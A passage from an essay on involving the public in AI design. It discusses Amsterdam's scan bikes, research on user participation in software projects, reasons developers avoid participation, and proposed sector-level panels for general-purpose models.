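Amsterdam involved residents in designing its "scan bikes", an AI image recognition service for public spaces. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) helped the city plan the process as a trial of ECNL's own engagement framework. According to ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle*, residents' involvement led to "concrete system changes" and increased trust in the city's willingness to act on feedback. But the account doesn't describe the changes or give the length of the pilot, so it provides little evidence about speed or performance. ECNL also had an interest in the success of its framework.

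Older research on business software covers many more projects. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (He and King, 2008) combined the results of earlier studies and found that user participation had small to moderate benefits, somewhat greater for users' attitudes and behaviour than for productivity. By convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small and one of 0.3 is moderate. Even at 0.3, participation would account for only 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in results between projects.

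Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues (1996) found the opposite in *Don't Underestimate the Problems of User Centredness in Software Development Projects*. In the 29 projects they studied, more user participation went with worse results. This could mean that users' requests disrupted the work. But managers may also involve users more when a project is difficult, which would make participation look harmful even if it helped. In this invented example, participation shortens every project by a month:

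| | Easy projects | Hard projects | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| With participation | 10 projects, 5 months each | 40 projects, 11 months each | 9.8 months |
| Without participation | 40 projects, 6 months each | 10 projects, 12 months each | 7.2 months |

The projects with participation take 2.6 months longer on average, but only because more of them are hard. Funding can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A well-funded company may be able to afford both user workshops and good engineers, and researchers would then credit the workshops for the engineers' work. Researchers could reduce both problems by having outsiders rate each project's difficulty before it starts, then comparing projects with similar ratings and budgets.

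These studies are also about people who use software, often at work, so they provide little evidence about people whom a system judges and who may want to stop it. Participation plausibly slows projects before launch, since meetings take time. Nobody has shown whether it also takes longer to reach a system that works well enough to keep.

### Why developers hold back

Cost is only one reason companies involve few outsiders. In Kallina and colleagues' survey of AI practitioners, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. While 32% said it affected people who don't use the system, 11% had involved them. Practitioners were no more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. They involved outsiders mainly through prototype and usability tests, when it was usually too late to change the system's purpose.

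Kallina and colleagues also interviewed ten practitioners. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. "We're going to get answers we don't want," one said. If managers avoid participation because they fear the answers, making it cheaper won't be enough to change their minds. The interviewees had volunteered and seemed unusually interested in involving people, so they may have noticed these conflicts more than most practitioners would.

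Participatory work also puts pressure on its organisers. Nearly all the interviewees saw themselves as mediators between their employer and people outside it, and one described being pushed to produce the findings management wanted. Academic researchers have different constraints. Lupetti and colleagues, who were starting their own project, describe having to balance their ideals of social justice against the limited time and money of funded research. They also list distance, language, money and time among the burdens that keep marginalised communities out of design work.

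A researcher with a one-year grant has little time to get to know a community, so it is easier to work through an organisation that already has contacts. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers and found that a project's outcome depends heavily on the relationships built during it. They recommend permanent institutions that connect researchers with communities. New projects would then not have to build these relationships from scratch, but the institutions would have a lot of influence over who gets invited.

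### Models built for everyone

Participation works best when people know the details of the setting where a system is used. Claimants, for example, can tell the benefits office that its letters arrive late. But a general-purpose language model has no single setting, because the same system serves the benefits office, a law firm and a teenager writing a poem. *Participation versus Scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) describes this conflict, and Lupetti and colleagues likewise contrast communities' local knowledge with models that are supposed to work everywhere.

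More money wouldn't solve this problem. At Snohomish's rate, a developer could pay 1,000 people for 40 hours each for $500,000. But these people could not foresee every use of the model, and very few of them would know about benefit claims. They would probably agree on broad principles, as the participants in Anthropic's experiment did, but such principles leave out most of the local detail that makes participation useful.

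Snohomish's recommendations have the same limitation. Youngblood thinks they could be a blueprint for other communities, and a rule requiring governments to disclose their use of AI could work almost anywhere because it doesn't depend on anything specific to Snohomish. But such a general rule would not help a county decide whether its emergency call software includes the right questions.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a layer between the general model and its local uses, where people in a sector such as health care or journalism would develop shared data, standards and rules for using general models. In welfare, benefits offices and claimants' groups could maintain a set of difficult test cases that any model must pass. Each office would then work with its own claimants on local questions, such as which letters the model may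 draft.

Sharing one panel across the sector would save a lot of time. If 200 benefits offices each held an assembly like Snohomish's, with 40 people spending 40 hours each, participants would spend 320,000 hours in total. A single sector panel of that size would take 1,600 hours. If each office then asked 10 claimants to spend four hours each on local questions, that would add 8,000 hours, for a total of 9,600.

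Participants in a sector or a single office don't control the underlying model. They can test it, restrict its use or choose a competitor, but they can't decide what data the developer trains it on. The developer may also change the model after the panel has approved it, so someone would have to repeat the tests after each update. Choosing between suppliers won't help if every available model makes the same mistake with claimants' letters.

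A large group of offices would have more bargaining power than one. If 200 offices refused to buy any model that failed the claimants' tests, developers would have a commercial reason to fix their models. But the offices would have to agree on the tests and be willing to go without a model until one passed. A sector panel would also probably rely on national charities and professional bodies to speak for claimants, which would bring back the problem of intermediaries.
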